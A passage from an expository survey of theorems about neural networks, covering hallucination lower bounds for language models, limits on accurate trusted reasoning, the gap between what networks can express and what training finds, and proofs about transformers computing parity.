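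Weakening the property can be harmless if the theorem's property was stronger than anyone needed. Dardashti takes an example from Michael Cuffaro. Bell's theorem rules out replacing quantum mechanics with a theory in which all causes act locally, but it does not rule out an ordinary computer program that reproduces the same measurement statistics, which is enough for someone who only wants a simulation. It is a mistake, however, to weaken the property until the theorem no longer applies and then keep using its old name.

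### A lower bound on hallucination

All four exits appear in the dispute over whether language models must hallucinate. A language model assigns a probability to every possible text and writes by drawing from those probabilities. A hallucination is a plausible falsehood in what it writes. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a lower bound on how often calibrated models hallucinate.

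A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala extend this idea to writing by grouping statements according to how likely the model is to produce them. The model is calibrated if the statements in each group are, on average, as frequent in real text as in the model's output. Miscalibration measures how far the model is from meeting this condition, on a scale from 0 to 1.

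Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, meaning facts that no rule would allow anyone to work out, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. They assume ideal training data: n independent documents, each with at most one such fact and no falsehoods. The monofact rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. With probability at least 99%, and whatever the learning algorithm:

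hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

Suppose there are 100 million documents, 20 million facts appear exactly once, miscalibration is 0.02, and there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact. The bound is then 0.2 − 0.02 − 0.0003 − 0.0007 = 0.179. When this model generates a claim about an arbitrary fact, the claim is false at least 17.9% of the time.

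The share of facts that appear only once in the training data estimates how often the next document would contain something new. This is because, if one document is removed at random, its fact is missing from the rest exactly when that fact appeared only once. In the example the share is 20%, so a calibrated model has to give unseen statements a total probability of about 20%. But nothing in the data distinguishes the true unseen statements from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

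A model that only repeated its training data would never hallucinate under these assumptions, but it would assign zero probability to statements that make up 20% of real text. Its miscalibration would be at least 0.2, and the bound would drop to zero or below. The theorem therefore permits a model that never hallucinates, provided it is worse at predicting text.

Kalai and Vempala paired this result with a possibility result. They described an algorithm that, in the example, recites a training fact 80% of the time and picks an unseen statement at random the other 20%. It is almost calibrated and hallucinates at most at the monofact rate, so nobody can prove a much higher lower bound on hallucination. The algorithm has no other use, and they acknowledge that it is not a good language model.

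The bound depends heavily on the assumption that the training data give no reason to expect one unseen statement to be more probable than another. (Kalai and Vempala also prove versions that allow limited differences.) If we assume only that unseen statements are equally likely to be true, the third term grows in proportion to n. In the example it becomes 30,000, which makes the bound minus 30,000 and therefore worthless. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the weaker bound becomes vacuous once the body of text is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

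The bound also does not predict what a particular model will do. Miao and Kearns tested it empirically in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). When they treated the inequality as an equation and fitted its coefficients, the coefficients varied considerably with the model and the data.

Kalai and Vempala write on the second page that their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable, although their title seems to apply to all good language models. They also note that the theorem does not cover arithmetic, because it follows rules, or most references to books and articles, because a real publication tends to appear in many places. The bound therefore gives no statistical reason for invented references, which were among the most notorious hallucinations at the time.

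### Saying "I don't know"

Kalai and Vempala's theorem does not include the option of declining to answer. Two years later, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, added questions and the answer "I don't know" to the theory. They also claim that language models meet the membership premise at one stage of their training. Developers first pretrain a base model to imitate a large body of text, then adjust its behaviour in post-training, for instance to make it a helpful assistant. The paper claims that the bound applies to base models because pretraining makes them calibrated.

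The original definition of calibration is often infeasible to measure, so a weaker one replaced it. The weaker definition uses the set of all responses to which the model gives more than a certain probability, and δ is the difference between how often the training text falls in this set and how often the model's own output does. An auditor can estimate δ by sampling. Pretraining adjusts the model to give real text as much probability as possible. If the model gave the set too much or too little probability in total, rescaling that probability slightly would improve the model's score on this objective. So δ is zero where no small adjustment improves the score.

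This is an unusually good argument for a membership premise because it derives membership from the training procedure. It does not extend to post-training, which has other objectives. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated afterward. This evidence is only suggestive, because multiple-choice calibration is a different quantity from δ.

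The new theorem also covers cases where the old one gave no useful bound. Each correct birthday has 364 wrong alternatives, so the third term of Kalai and Vempala's bound would be 300/364, or 0.82, which is too large for the bound to imply any errors. The corresponding term in the new bound is 2/364, or 0.005. If there are 100 million training examples, 20% of them are questions answered only once in the data, and δ is 0.02, then a base model gets at least 16% wrong.

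Even so, Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable in general. Their counterexample is a program that uses a database to answer a fixed set of questions, such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", uses a calculator to do well-formed sums, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it answers so little that few people would want to use it.

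Having the option to answer "I don't know" is not enough on its own. The new bound holds even when the training text contains this answer, because a calibrated model will give it only about as often as it appears in the text. To avoid errors, the model has to give it more often, which makes δ large. The word "calibrated" can mislead here, because in everyday language people might well call a model calibrated if it declines whenever it is unsure. Such a model conveys its confidence accurately, but it no longer imitates the text accurately.

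Post-trained models still hallucinate even though this escape is open, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers try to do well on. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score (0.01) than declining to answer (0). They propose a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with the confidence threshold t stated in the instructions. If t is 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. Someone who is 80% sure then expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering and does better to decline, while someone who is 95% sure expects 0.5 points and does better to answer.

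Additional resources only partly help. Kalai and Vempala mention having a model look facts up in a database while writing, and several studies have found that search reduces hallucination. But when a search finds nothing, the same scoring rule still rewards a guess. Research continues on why models hallucinate instead of abstaining, for instance in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026).

### A theorem about systems that may abstain

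Abstention opened a way past the first bound, and a further impossibility theorem then appeared for systems that use it. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, consider systems that either solve a problem or say "don't know". They define three properties:

- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. If it answers at all, with any probability above zero, the answer must be correct.
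- A group of people trusts the system if each of them assumes that it is accurate.
- A system has human-level reasoning if, for every problem to which a human has a provably correct solution, the system solves it with some probability above zero.

No system that is accurate and trusted has human-level reasoning in this sense. The proof adapts arguments by Gödel and Turing, and is short if the system, A, always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. It uses a program G that runs A on the question "Does G eventually stop?", then runs forever if A answers "yes" and stops otherwise. If A answered "yes", G would run forever and the answer would be wrong. An accurate A therefore never answers "yes", so G stops. That makes "no" wrong too, so A can only answer "don't know". But anyone who assumes that A is accurate can use this same reasoning to prove that G stops. The full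 proof also covers systems that are random or may never finish.

Engineers could train a new system to give the right answer about G, but the new system would fail on another program, as with the verifiers in Rice's theorem.

Panigrahy and Sharan also show that some obvious ways around their result fail. One is to relax accuracy, requiring only that the probability with which A answers "halts" be within 0.25 of the true probability of halting. As long as A itself always finishes, there is still a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99 and on which A always abstains. Another is to ask only whether a program halts within T steps, which does not help a system that has slightly less than T steps to answer. A system with enough time beyond T can answer by running the program.

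Few systems in use today meet the definitions. Kalai and Vempala remark that language models commonly give every string of text a positive probability. Such a model sometimes states falsehoods, even if rarely, so it is not accurate. It does have human-level reasoning under the definition, because it has some tiny probability of producing the right answer. Even a coin toss meets that definition on yes-or-no questions. These cases don't contradict the theorem, because neither the model nor the coin is accurate, but they show that the defined property is far from what people ordinarily mean by human-level reasoning.

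The systems that come closest are verification tools that answer only when they have found a proof and otherwise return "don't know". If the tool's rules are sound and its users assume so, the theorem applies, and the tool will fail on a program whose behavior its users can determine. This limit is real but small, because the failure on G does not show a lack of ability in any ordinary sense. G runs A and does the opposite of whatever A outputs. The same trick works on people. Suppose someone asks Alice whether she will refrain from answering "yes" to this very question. If she says "yes", she is wrong. If she stays silent, the correct answer is "yes", which Bob can give but she cannot.

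Panigrahy and Sharan distance their result from John Lucas and Roger Penrose's well-known argument that Gödel's theorem separates minds from machines, and they do not claim that human reasoning is superior. They also acknowledge that theirs is a worst-case result, that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and that looser definitions may allow all three properties together. Most users can therefore escape the result by asking for a weaker property, and they lose little by doing so. For example, the theorem does not forbid a hospital from having a system that is right 99.99% of the time and answers nearly everything a good doctor could.

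### A theorem whose author lists the exits

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) treats a language model as a collection of components, each with partial knowledge, that compete to influence the answer. It sets four requirements: the components report truthfully, the answer contains no more confidence than they supplied, every relevant component contributes, and the answer is the best that the available knowledge supports. The paper proves in three settings that these requirements can conflict, and explains for each setting when the conflict disappears.

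His first theorem applies only if all the components hold a relevant fact and compete to assert it. The second, which rests on Jensen's inequality, applies only if two components give different probabilities to the word (strictly, the token) that comes next. For example, if two components give that word probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, their average loss under the usual logarithmic penalty is 0.51. The averaged forecast of 0.65 has a loss of only 0.43, so the combination looks better than its parts can account for. If both components had given 0.65, the two losses would be equal.

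The third theorem is about the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and does not require disagreement. However, it depends on a particular rule for crediting each component with its share of the result, and Karpowicz notes that a different rule would bring back a condition like those in the other theorems. He suggests reading the whole impossibility result as constructive, since designers can use it to see what they can trade for what. This reading is very close to Dardashti's "go theorem" and much more modest than the claim in the paper's title.

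When the theorems apply, they establish that an answer was given with too much confidence, but the answer may still be true. The amount of excess confidence also depends on how someone divides the network into components, which the network itself does not determine. So the third theorem, which is the easiest to apply to a real model, provides little evidence about how often the model says false things.

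Karpowicz himself proposes weakening the property to be certified. In general, nothing inside a model can certify that its answer is true, but a checker given a set of approved evidence can sometimes certify that the answer stays within what the evidence implies. He acknowledges that a supported answer can be false if the evidence is false, that a correct answer may lack support, and that people still have to decide what counts as evidence.

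## Why does a proof that a solution exists not show that training will find it?

Someone who changes a system so that an impossibility theorem no longer applies still has to find a version that works. For example, hidden units made it possible for networks to compute XOR, but people could not use them on larger tasks without a method for finding the weights. Most existence proofs about neural networks, including the best-known one, the universal approximation theorem, provide no such method.

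### What universal approximation leaves out

The theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer, whose units may apply almost any non-linear function to their input, as long as it is not a polynomial. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any margin of error, some such network has an output within that margin of the function throughout the region.

For example, a network with a single input x can approximate x² between 0 and 1 to within 0.01 using 199 threshold units. Unit i turns on when x exceeds i/200, and its output weight is the rise in x² over the preceding 1/200. Adding up the weights of the units that are on gives a staircase that equals x² at the left edge of every step. Since x² rises by at most 0.01 over each step, the staircase is never off by more than that.

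The theorem fixes the function and the margin before it states that a network exists, so the number of units depends on both. A grid with 200 divisions for each of ten inputs already has about 10^23 cells, and the theorem puts no limit on the size of the network needed. The construction also uses the values of x² at points we choose, whereas training has only a finite set of examples. Infinitely many continuous functions fit those examples, and the theorem applies to all of them, including the wrong ones, so it doesn't show which one training will produce.

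A network may be able to express much that it never learns. Expressivity, or what some setting of the parameters can compute, depends only on the architecture. Learnability, or which functions training finds from data, also depends on the examples, the starting parameters, the update rule and the number of steps. In *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) note that theorists have often characterised what transformers can do by handcrafting weights, but few have investigated whether training can find such solutions. Their paper gives preliminary bounds on how many examples training needs for solutions written in C-RASP, a small programming language for describing what transformers compute.

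Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts from parameters that are typically random. It then uses backpropagation to lower the loss in many small steps, where the loss measures how badly the outputs fit the examples. Even when a correct parameter setting exists, gradient descent may fail to reach it, end at another setting that fits the examples about as well, or move away from it.

### Training may never arrive

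In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) invented SpamLang, a language in which every text is one randomly chosen symbol repeated to the end. A language model only has to copy the previous symbol, so failure to learn SpamLang is surprising.

A language model's last layer converts a list of D numbers into a score for each of the V symbols in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Godey and Artzi prove that a transformer can handle SpamLang almost perfectly for any V, as long as D is at least 2. Two numbers are enough because the V symbols can be placed at different points on a circle centred at zero. The network outputs the current symbol's point, and each symbol's score is the dot product of its own point with that output. The current symbol gets the highest score, and multiplying all the scores by a large enough constant brings its probability arbitrarily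 close to 1.

They then trained a transformer with D = 576 and 106 million parameters (not counting the layers that encode the vocabulary) on 41 million symbols of SpamLang. With a vocabulary of 16,384, the sample they printed repeats its symbol correctly. At 32,768 the samples contain many errors, and at 131,072 they are mostly nonsense. No learning rate (step size) that they tried made training converge properly at the largest vocabulary sizes.

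The proposed explanation is that the last layer blocks most of the error signal. Backpropagation starts with an error for each of the V scores, and the last layer compresses these into D numbers before any earlier layer is adjusted. In five families of pretrained language models, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3, this compression removed 95–99% of the signal's size. SpamLang is weaker evidence for this explanation than for the failure itself, because every run used the same amount of text. Each symbol appeared about 40,000 times with a vocabulary of 1,024 but only about 300 times with the largest vocabulary. The larger vocabularies may have failed partly because each symbol had fewer examples, and longer training might have helped.

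A theorem can also show that training will fail to find a solution that exists. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random parameters almost surely has many inputs where changing any single symbol leaves the answer the same. The function that returns the first symbol of its input has no such inputs, since changing the first symbol always changes the answer. The paper concludes that transformers cannot learn this function, or parity, once inputs are long enough. This impossibility result is about learnability and applies to transformers that start from random parameters.

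### Training may settle on something else

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied how BERT, a small language model from 2018, handles logic puzzles in simple English. Each puzzle lists some facts ("Alice is smart") and some rules ("If smart, evil"), and the task is to decide whether a further statement follows. The puzzles use at most 30 adjectives and need at most six steps of reasoning.

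The researchers first wrote weights for BERT by hand. The first layer parses the text, and each later layer applies the rules once and marks whatever has become provable. With 12 layers, these weights solve every puzzle in the set.

The puzzles came from two methods. The "rules first" method picks facts and rules at random and works out the answers. The "labels first" method randomly labels statements true or false, then picks facts and rules consistent with those labels. Either method can produce any puzzle in the set, and each supplied 560,000 examples, split between training and testing.

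| Trained on | Tested on | 2 steps of reasoning | 6 steps of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.7% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.3% | 57.3% |
| Labels first | Labels first | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Labels first | Rules first | 53.0% | 69.2% |

The handwritten weights would score 100% in every row, because the correct reasoning doesn't depend on how someone generated the puzzle. The trained networks had learned statistical regularities instead. For example, adding rules can make more statements provable but never fewer, so the number of rules helps predict the answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that there may be countless such regularities and that removing them all from the data is infeasible. Training on both types of puzzle gave nearly perfect scores on both, but accuracy on six-step puzzles fell to 55.2% after the researchers slightly changed the "labels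 first" method.

The training data favoured the correct solution slightly. A network that gets 95.5% of six-step puzzles right still makes mistakes that the handwritten weights would avoid, so its loss could have fallen further. But gradient descent moves the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss from their current values, and counting a puzzle's rules lowers it early in training. BERT's failure is little evidence about what today's much larger models can learn. It does show that a high score on test data from the same source as the training data is no evidence that training has found the solution constructed in the proof.

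### Training may leave a correct setting

Training may also fail to stay at a correct setting once it gets there. Suppose that one parameter is a distance w from its correct value and that the loss is 50w². The slope of the loss is then 100w, so gradient descent with a step size of 0.03 subtracts 3w and leaves −2w. Each step doubles the size of the error. If the loss were 5w², the same step size would leave 0.7w and the error would shrink. Both losses are zero when w is zero, but training usually estimates the slope from a small batch of examples, and an inaccurate estimate can push the parameter off its correct value. Later steps then bring it back if the loss is 5w², but move it further away if the loss is 50w².

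Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025), in *Mind The Gap*, tested how stable correct settings are by using neural compilation, which translates an algorithm directly into a network's weights. They used graph attention networks, which keep a list of numbers for each node of a graph and repeatedly update all the nodes at once, each using information from its neighbours. They compiled breadth-first search, which explores a graph outward from a starting node one layer at a time, and Bellman-Ford, which finds shortest paths.

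When Saldyt and Kambhampati trained the two compiled networks further, average accuracy was about 81% and 82%, where an exact algorithm scores 100%. The standard deviations were about 15 percentage points, and the best runs reached 97.7% and 100%. Results depended heavily on the order of the examples. Saldyt and Kambhampati attribute the drift from the compiled solutions to noise from the small batches and to compiled weights storing crucial information in single numbers. Their plots also show a flatter loss around the trained solutions than around the compiled ones, which fits the arithmetic above, although they used a more elaborate update rule. They add that the earlier work on BERT found the same instability in its handwritten weights.

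### Comparing compiled networks with trained ones

Most of *Mind The Gap* concerns networks trained from scratch. Saldyt and Kambhampati added a third algorithm, depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes before backing up to try another. For their baseline results, they trained at least 128 networks on small graphs from a standard benchmark of textbook algorithms and tested them on larger graphs.

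Breadth-first search averaged 94.8%, Bellman-Ford 86.6% and depth-first search 11.8%. On graphs of the sizes used in training, all three reached about 99%.

Differences between the two search algorithms' traces do not seem to explain the result. Training normally includes traces, which record an algorithm's intermediate states, and those of depth-first search are longer and more complicated. Saldyt and Kambhampati lengthened the traces of breadth-first search by making it visit one neighbour at a time, and it still averaged 92.9%. When they cut the traces of depth-first search down to the essentials, it still averaged only 11.7%. With no traces at all, breadth-first search averaged 98.7% and depth-first search averaged 16.5%.

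Saldyt and Kambhampati conclude that gradient descent is best at learning shallow parallel algorithms, which do many things at once in few steps, though they call this hypothesis preliminary. Computer scientists know how to run breadth-first search this way, but they conjecture that depth-first search is inherently sequential.

However, they give compiled weights only for breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford. The 11.8% on depth-first search is clear evidence that training failed, but without weights known to work for that algorithm, nobody can tell from the score whether training missed a good setting or whether these networks have no setting that works on larger graphs. The 99% on small graphs doesn't settle this, because a method that works on small graphs may not work on larger ones.

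Saldyt and Kambhampati display compiled weights that run the other two algorithms, but these weights use an extra table of numbers whose size depends on the size of the graph. The networks behind the averages above had no such table, so comparing the two needs care. Saldyt and Kambhampati write that the table is not strictly necessary, but they do not display weights that work without it. The most convincing gap between what a network can compute and what training finds is in their smallest networks. About 500 parameters are enough to run Bellman-Ford exactly, yet 1,024 training runs on networks of this size, with the architecture modified to suit the algorithm, averaged 74.4% and the best reached 88.8%.

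Even the successful networks did not run the textbook algorithm. In networks trained on breadth-first search, the attention between nodes slightly resembled that of the compiled network for the first few steps and then diverged. A proof about how the compiled network works therefore need not apply to a trained network that gives the same answers.

### Theorems about the training run

The most thorough way to close the gap is to prove a theorem about training itself, of the form "every network trained in this way for at least this long has P". Because such a theorem is universal, it allows the same one-step inference as an impossibility theorem: if s was trained in this way for that long, then s has P. The premise that s falls under the theorem now has to cover the data, the starting parameters and the update rule as well as the architecture.

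*Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (Huang, Wang and Lee, 2025) proves an impossibility result, a possibility result and a training theorem for the same task. The network is given n examples, each consisting of d numbers and their weighted sum, and must compute the d weights.

- A single layer of simplified attention that answers immediately can do no better than one step of gradient descent on the examples. With 100 unknown weights and 200 examples, their formula implies that about a third of the squared error remains on average, whatever the layer's parameters.
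- If the layer may write down intermediate guesses and read them back, which is a form of chain of thought, some setting of its parameters takes a further step with every guess. Given enough examples, the number of guesses needed to make the error tiny grows only with the logarithm of d.
- Training reaches approximately that setting.

The third result assumes that training uses an unlimited supply of random inputs from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, infinitely small steps, and correct intermediate guesses to learn from. In use, the network has to build on its own guesses, but Huang and colleagues prove that small errors don't accumulate, even if the inputs are distributed somewhat differently from those in training.

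The starting point of training is a more serious restriction. The theorem assumes that training starts with zeros in every block of parameters that the hand-built solution doesn't use and with a matching structure in the two main blocks. It also holds one other parameter fixed at its value in that solution. The theorem therefore shows that training can complete a solution whose basic structure is already in place, which is a much weaker result than showing that training can find one from a random start.

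Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn*, avoid that head start by initializing all the parameters to zero. A one-layer transformer learns to imitate a "teacher" that averages the inputs at certain positions and applies fixed weights to them. Several standard models have this form, including a type of layer used in image recognition. The paper proves that the transformer's parameters converge to the teacher's, and that the excess loss after T steps is proportional to 1/T, with matching upper and lower bounds.

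Training also avoids settling on a different solution, because the trained network ends up with nearly the same parameters as the teacher. It therefore behaves like the teacher on other data too, and a second theorem proves this for any inputs that are not too widely spread.

The assumptions are again strong: one layer, attention that depends on an input's position but not its content, Gaussian inputs and unlimited data. The step size must also be small, and its upper limit shrinks as the number of inputs grows. At the largest step size the theorem allows, training with twice as many inputs needs about 90 times as many steps to reach the same total loss.

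One experiment used images of handwritten digits, which are not Gaussian inputs. The transformer recovered most of the teacher's pattern of attention, but not for patches at the edges of the image, which are almost entirely blank. Blank patches contribute nothing to the output, so other parameters there would fit the training data as well as the teacher's. The transformer could therefore give a different answer from the teacher's on a later image with something in those patches.

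### Writing the weights by hand

When a proof gives explicit weights, people can install them and skip training, as with the XOR network, the handwritten BERT and the compiled graph networks. The proof then applies directly to the installed system. But this requires knowing the algorithm, and anyone who knows it can usually run it as an ordinary program with less computation. People train networks mainly for tasks such as recognising faces, where nobody knows how to write the algorithm.

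Saldyt and Kambhampati suggest that handwritten weights might still be useful as one part of a larger trained network, for algorithms that are particularly hard to learn. Engineers would then have to freeze the handwritten part or accept that further training may damage it. Freezing preserves the guarantee for that part, but the rest of the network still has to learn when to use it and how to use its output.

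### Changing the supervision

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, studied a task in which several arms extend from a central node. A language model receives a shuffled list of the edges and the node at the end of one arm, and has to write out that arm from the centre outward. Frydenlund had already proved that ordinary language models can express the task. But with standard training they choose the right arm no more often than chance, even when the graph has only nine nodes. Small changes to the training examples can make training succeed.

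The cause is that standard training gives the model the correct earlier nodes when it predicts each node. After the first node, the model only has to look up which edge comes next, and it learns this shortcut quickly. Only the first node requires a search, and that node doesn't provide enough signal to learn from.

One remedy is to ask for a node anywhere along the arm during training, not always the one at the end. Nearby nodes are easy to find, and finding them is part of finding more distant ones. Other remedies include hiding some of the earlier nodes of the answer, varying the size of the graphs, and training on branching trees before testing on the original task. Frydenlund argues that all these remedies work because they break the task into smaller versions of itself.

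More supervision does not always help. The original task failed because the model could read too much of the correct answer. Asking it to match up the two ends of every arm before answering helped in only 4 of 80 runs. The graph networks above did slightly better without traces than with them. Whether extra information helps seems to depend on whether it teaches a step that the full solution needs, as the correct intermediate guesses do in Huang and colleagues' theorem.

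None of Frydenlund's remedies kept working as the graphs grew, and the largest graph in the experiments had five arms of 15 nodes. The researchers who introduced the task had taken models' failure on it as evidence that training models to predict the next symbol is inadequate for planning. Frydenlund's results still refute that claim, because it is universal and a single success is enough to refute it. When Frydenlund went back to the original data settings, asking for a random node along the arm worked in just 3 of 20 runs, so an experimenter who tried only a few runs could easily have seen no success.

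### Repeating the search

If one training run succeeds with probability p, then at least one of N independent runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. At p = 1%, 500 runs give a better than 99% chance of success. At one in a billion, all 500 would almost certainly fail. An existence theorem gives no information about p. On XOR, training almost always succeeded, so p was close to 1. In Saldyt and Kambhampati's smallest networks for breadth-first search, without modifications, the average run scored 81.6% and the best of 1,024 scored 99.6%, so repetition helped a great deal but did not produce a perfect network.

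Repeated training also requires a way to recognise success. For XOR, anyone can check all four inputs. Most tasks have too many inputs to check, and a sample may miss the ones on which the network fails. If Zhang and colleagues had trained a thousand copies of BERT and kept the one that scored best on the type of puzzle it was trained on, that copy might well have relied on statistical regularities too.

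More training runs don't fix a faulty check. If one run in a thousand produces a correct network and one in a hundred produces an incorrect network that passes the check, then about ten of every eleven networks that pass will be incorrect, no matter how many runs there are.

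## What happened when both kinds of result were proved for one task?

The parity task asks whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or an odd number of 1s. For two bits, this is the XOR task. Researchers have proved that some transformers cannot compute parity and that slightly different ones can. "Compute" here means giving the right answer on strings of every length with one fixed set of parameters.

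Parity is easy for an ordinary program, which reads the bits in order and only has to keep track of whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. Recurrent networks, an older design that also reads one symbol at a time, learn parity readily and handle longer strings than they trained on. A transformer processes all the symbols at once, through a fixed number of layers.

### Attention to a single position

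A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in the string. The list starts as a code for the symbol at that position combined with a code for the position itself, called a positional encoding. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions. For a given position, a head calculates a score for every position it can read, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs a weighted average of information from those positions. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

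Real systems use soft attention, which gives a position with score s a weight proportional to e^s, so every position has some influence. Theorists also study unique hard attention, which gives all the weight to the position with the highest score.

Hahn (2020), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that no transformer with unique hard attention computes parity. Each head in such a transformer reads only one position, but Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, point out that the whole string can influence which position that is. For example, one head can check whether a string consists entirely of 1s by giving 0s a higher score than 1s, so that it reads a 0 if there is one anywhere. Hahn's result therefore doesn't follow just from the fact that a few heads read only a few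 positions.

Setting a single bit to 0 fixes that head's output, whatever the other bits are. Hahn showed that every transformer of this kind has a similar weakness. His proof fixes some of the bits so that they attract the heads in the first layer, then fixes some more to attract the heads in the next layer, and so on, until the output depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c does not grow with the length of the string. A long enough string has an unfixed bit outside those c, and flipping it changes the parity but not the output.

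The theorem shows that any fixed transformer fails on some sufficiently long string. It does not rule out using a different transformer for each length. For strings of 100 bits, a transformer with 100 heads could read one bit with each head and compute the answer with a large enough feed-forward network.

### Right answers with vanishing confidence

*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) constructs a two-layer transformer that computes parity with perfect accuracy. The transformer uses soft attention, so it is outside Hahn's class. Its positional encoding gives position i of a string of length n the number i/n, which can be compared with the fraction of 1s calculated by a head that weights all positions equally. In the string 10110, that fraction is 3/5, which matches the encoding of position 3. If the encoding also records that 3 is odd, the network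 can determine that the number of 1s is odd.

Hahn had also proved a limit on soft attention, which this construction does not violate. Changing one bit changes an average over n positions by about 1/n. It has a similarly small effect on the network's output if the parameters and encodings stay within fixed bounds and there is no layer normalisation. A string with 500 1s and a string that differs by one bit, with 501, need opposite answers, so the network can give the right answer only slightly more than 50% probability for each. As strings get longer, that probability falls towards 50%, although it can stay above it.

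Layer normalisation can restore the confidence. It subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides the result by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With ε = 0, it turns the list (0.0001, −0.0001) into (1, −1), and an even smaller difference would give the same result. With ε = 0.00001, a common setting, the result is only about (0.03, −0.03). Chiang and Cholak showed that their transformer can be made arbitrarily confident if ε is zero, but that its confidence still disappears on long strings if ε is positive.

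By 2022, there was an impossibility theorem for one class of models and an explicit example of a model in another class that could do the task. Chiang and Cholak tried to reach that solution by training, but failed. They observed that a small change to one of its parameters increased the loss so much that gradient descent could hardly recover the solution. In other studies, transformers trained on short strings failed on longer ones.

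### Sensitivity and steep minima

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explained the difficulty in terms of sensitivity. A function's sensitivity on a string is the number of bits that, if flipped alone, would change the answer. Average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all strings of a given length.

On three bits, parity can be compared with majority (are there more 1s than 0s?) and with a function called FIRST (is the first bit 1?).

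| Strings | Parity | Majority | FIRST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 001, 010, 100 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 011, 101, 110 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 111 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |

For example, the majority answer for 001 is "no". Flipping either 0 produces two 1s and changes the answer to "yes", but flipping the 1 leaves it at "no", so the sensitivity is 2.

The difference in sensitivity between parity and majority grows with string length. Parity has sensitivity n on every string of n bits, because flipping any bit changes the answer. Majority's average sensitivity grows only like √n, because most strings are too far from a tie for one flip to change the answer. With 101 bits, majority's average sensitivity is about 8, and about 84% of strings have sensitivity 0.

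Hahn and Rofin proved that a transformer can compute a very sensitive function on long strings only if it has large parameters or its layer normalisation greatly magnifies small differences. For parity, this requirement grows with string length. Large magnification is fragile because it occurs only when the numbers being normalised are almost equal. If they differ by about 0.001, layer normalisation multiplies the differences by about 1,000. A slight change in the parameters may increase the differences to 0.01, which reduces the multiplier to 100.

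Their main theorem measures this fragility by the average squared change in the output when all the parameters move a small distance in a random direction. The correct outputs are +1 and −1. For any transformer that computes parity and has lists much longer than its number of layers, this average approaches about 1 on long strings, however small the movement. A network that always outputs 0, halfway between the two answers, also has an average squared error of 1. So almost any slight change ruins the network on long enough strings. The theorem gives no such bound for majority or FIRST.

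Parity solutions lie in very steep valleys of the loss. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and found that the steepness rose with string length for parity. For the other functions, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. They discarded runs that failed to converge, so these measurements describe solutions that training did reach. Transformers can therefore learn parity on short strings. In 39 successful runs at 25 bits, the loss dropped suddenly to zero when the steepness jumped.

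Hahn and Rofin acknowledge that the theorem describes the shape of the loss but not the path of training. A steep valley in the loss makes it harder for gradient descent to settle there, but does not rule it out. They also acknowledge that the theorem holds in the limit of very long strings and does not give the steepness at a particular length.

### One layer is too few and four are enough

*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proved that no single-layer transformer computes parity, even with soft attention and unlimited precision. Chiang and Cholak's transformer computes it with two layers, so two is the minimum.

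The proof uses average sensitivity again. In a single layer, each bit adds amounts to the numerator and denominator of a head's weighted average that depend only on whether that bit is 0 or 1. Each number that a head produces is therefore a ratio of two linear expressions in the bits. The rest of the calculation amounts to checking a fixed number of polynomial inequalities, whose degree does not increase with n. By a 2014 theorem of Daniel Kane's, the average sensitivity of such inequalities is at most √n times a power of log n, while parity's is n. Majority comes close to this limit, but one layer can compute it because a single head can average the bits and compare the result with a threshold just above one half.

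Kozachinskiy and colleagues also constructed a new transformer for parity. The earlier ones all needed something that engineers rarely use or cannot use in training.

| Construction | Layers | Impractical feature |
|---|---|---|
| Chiang and Cholak, 2022 | 2 | Positional encoding depends on the length of the string |
| Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025 | 3 | Every position must read the whole string, and the encoding may grow at any rate |
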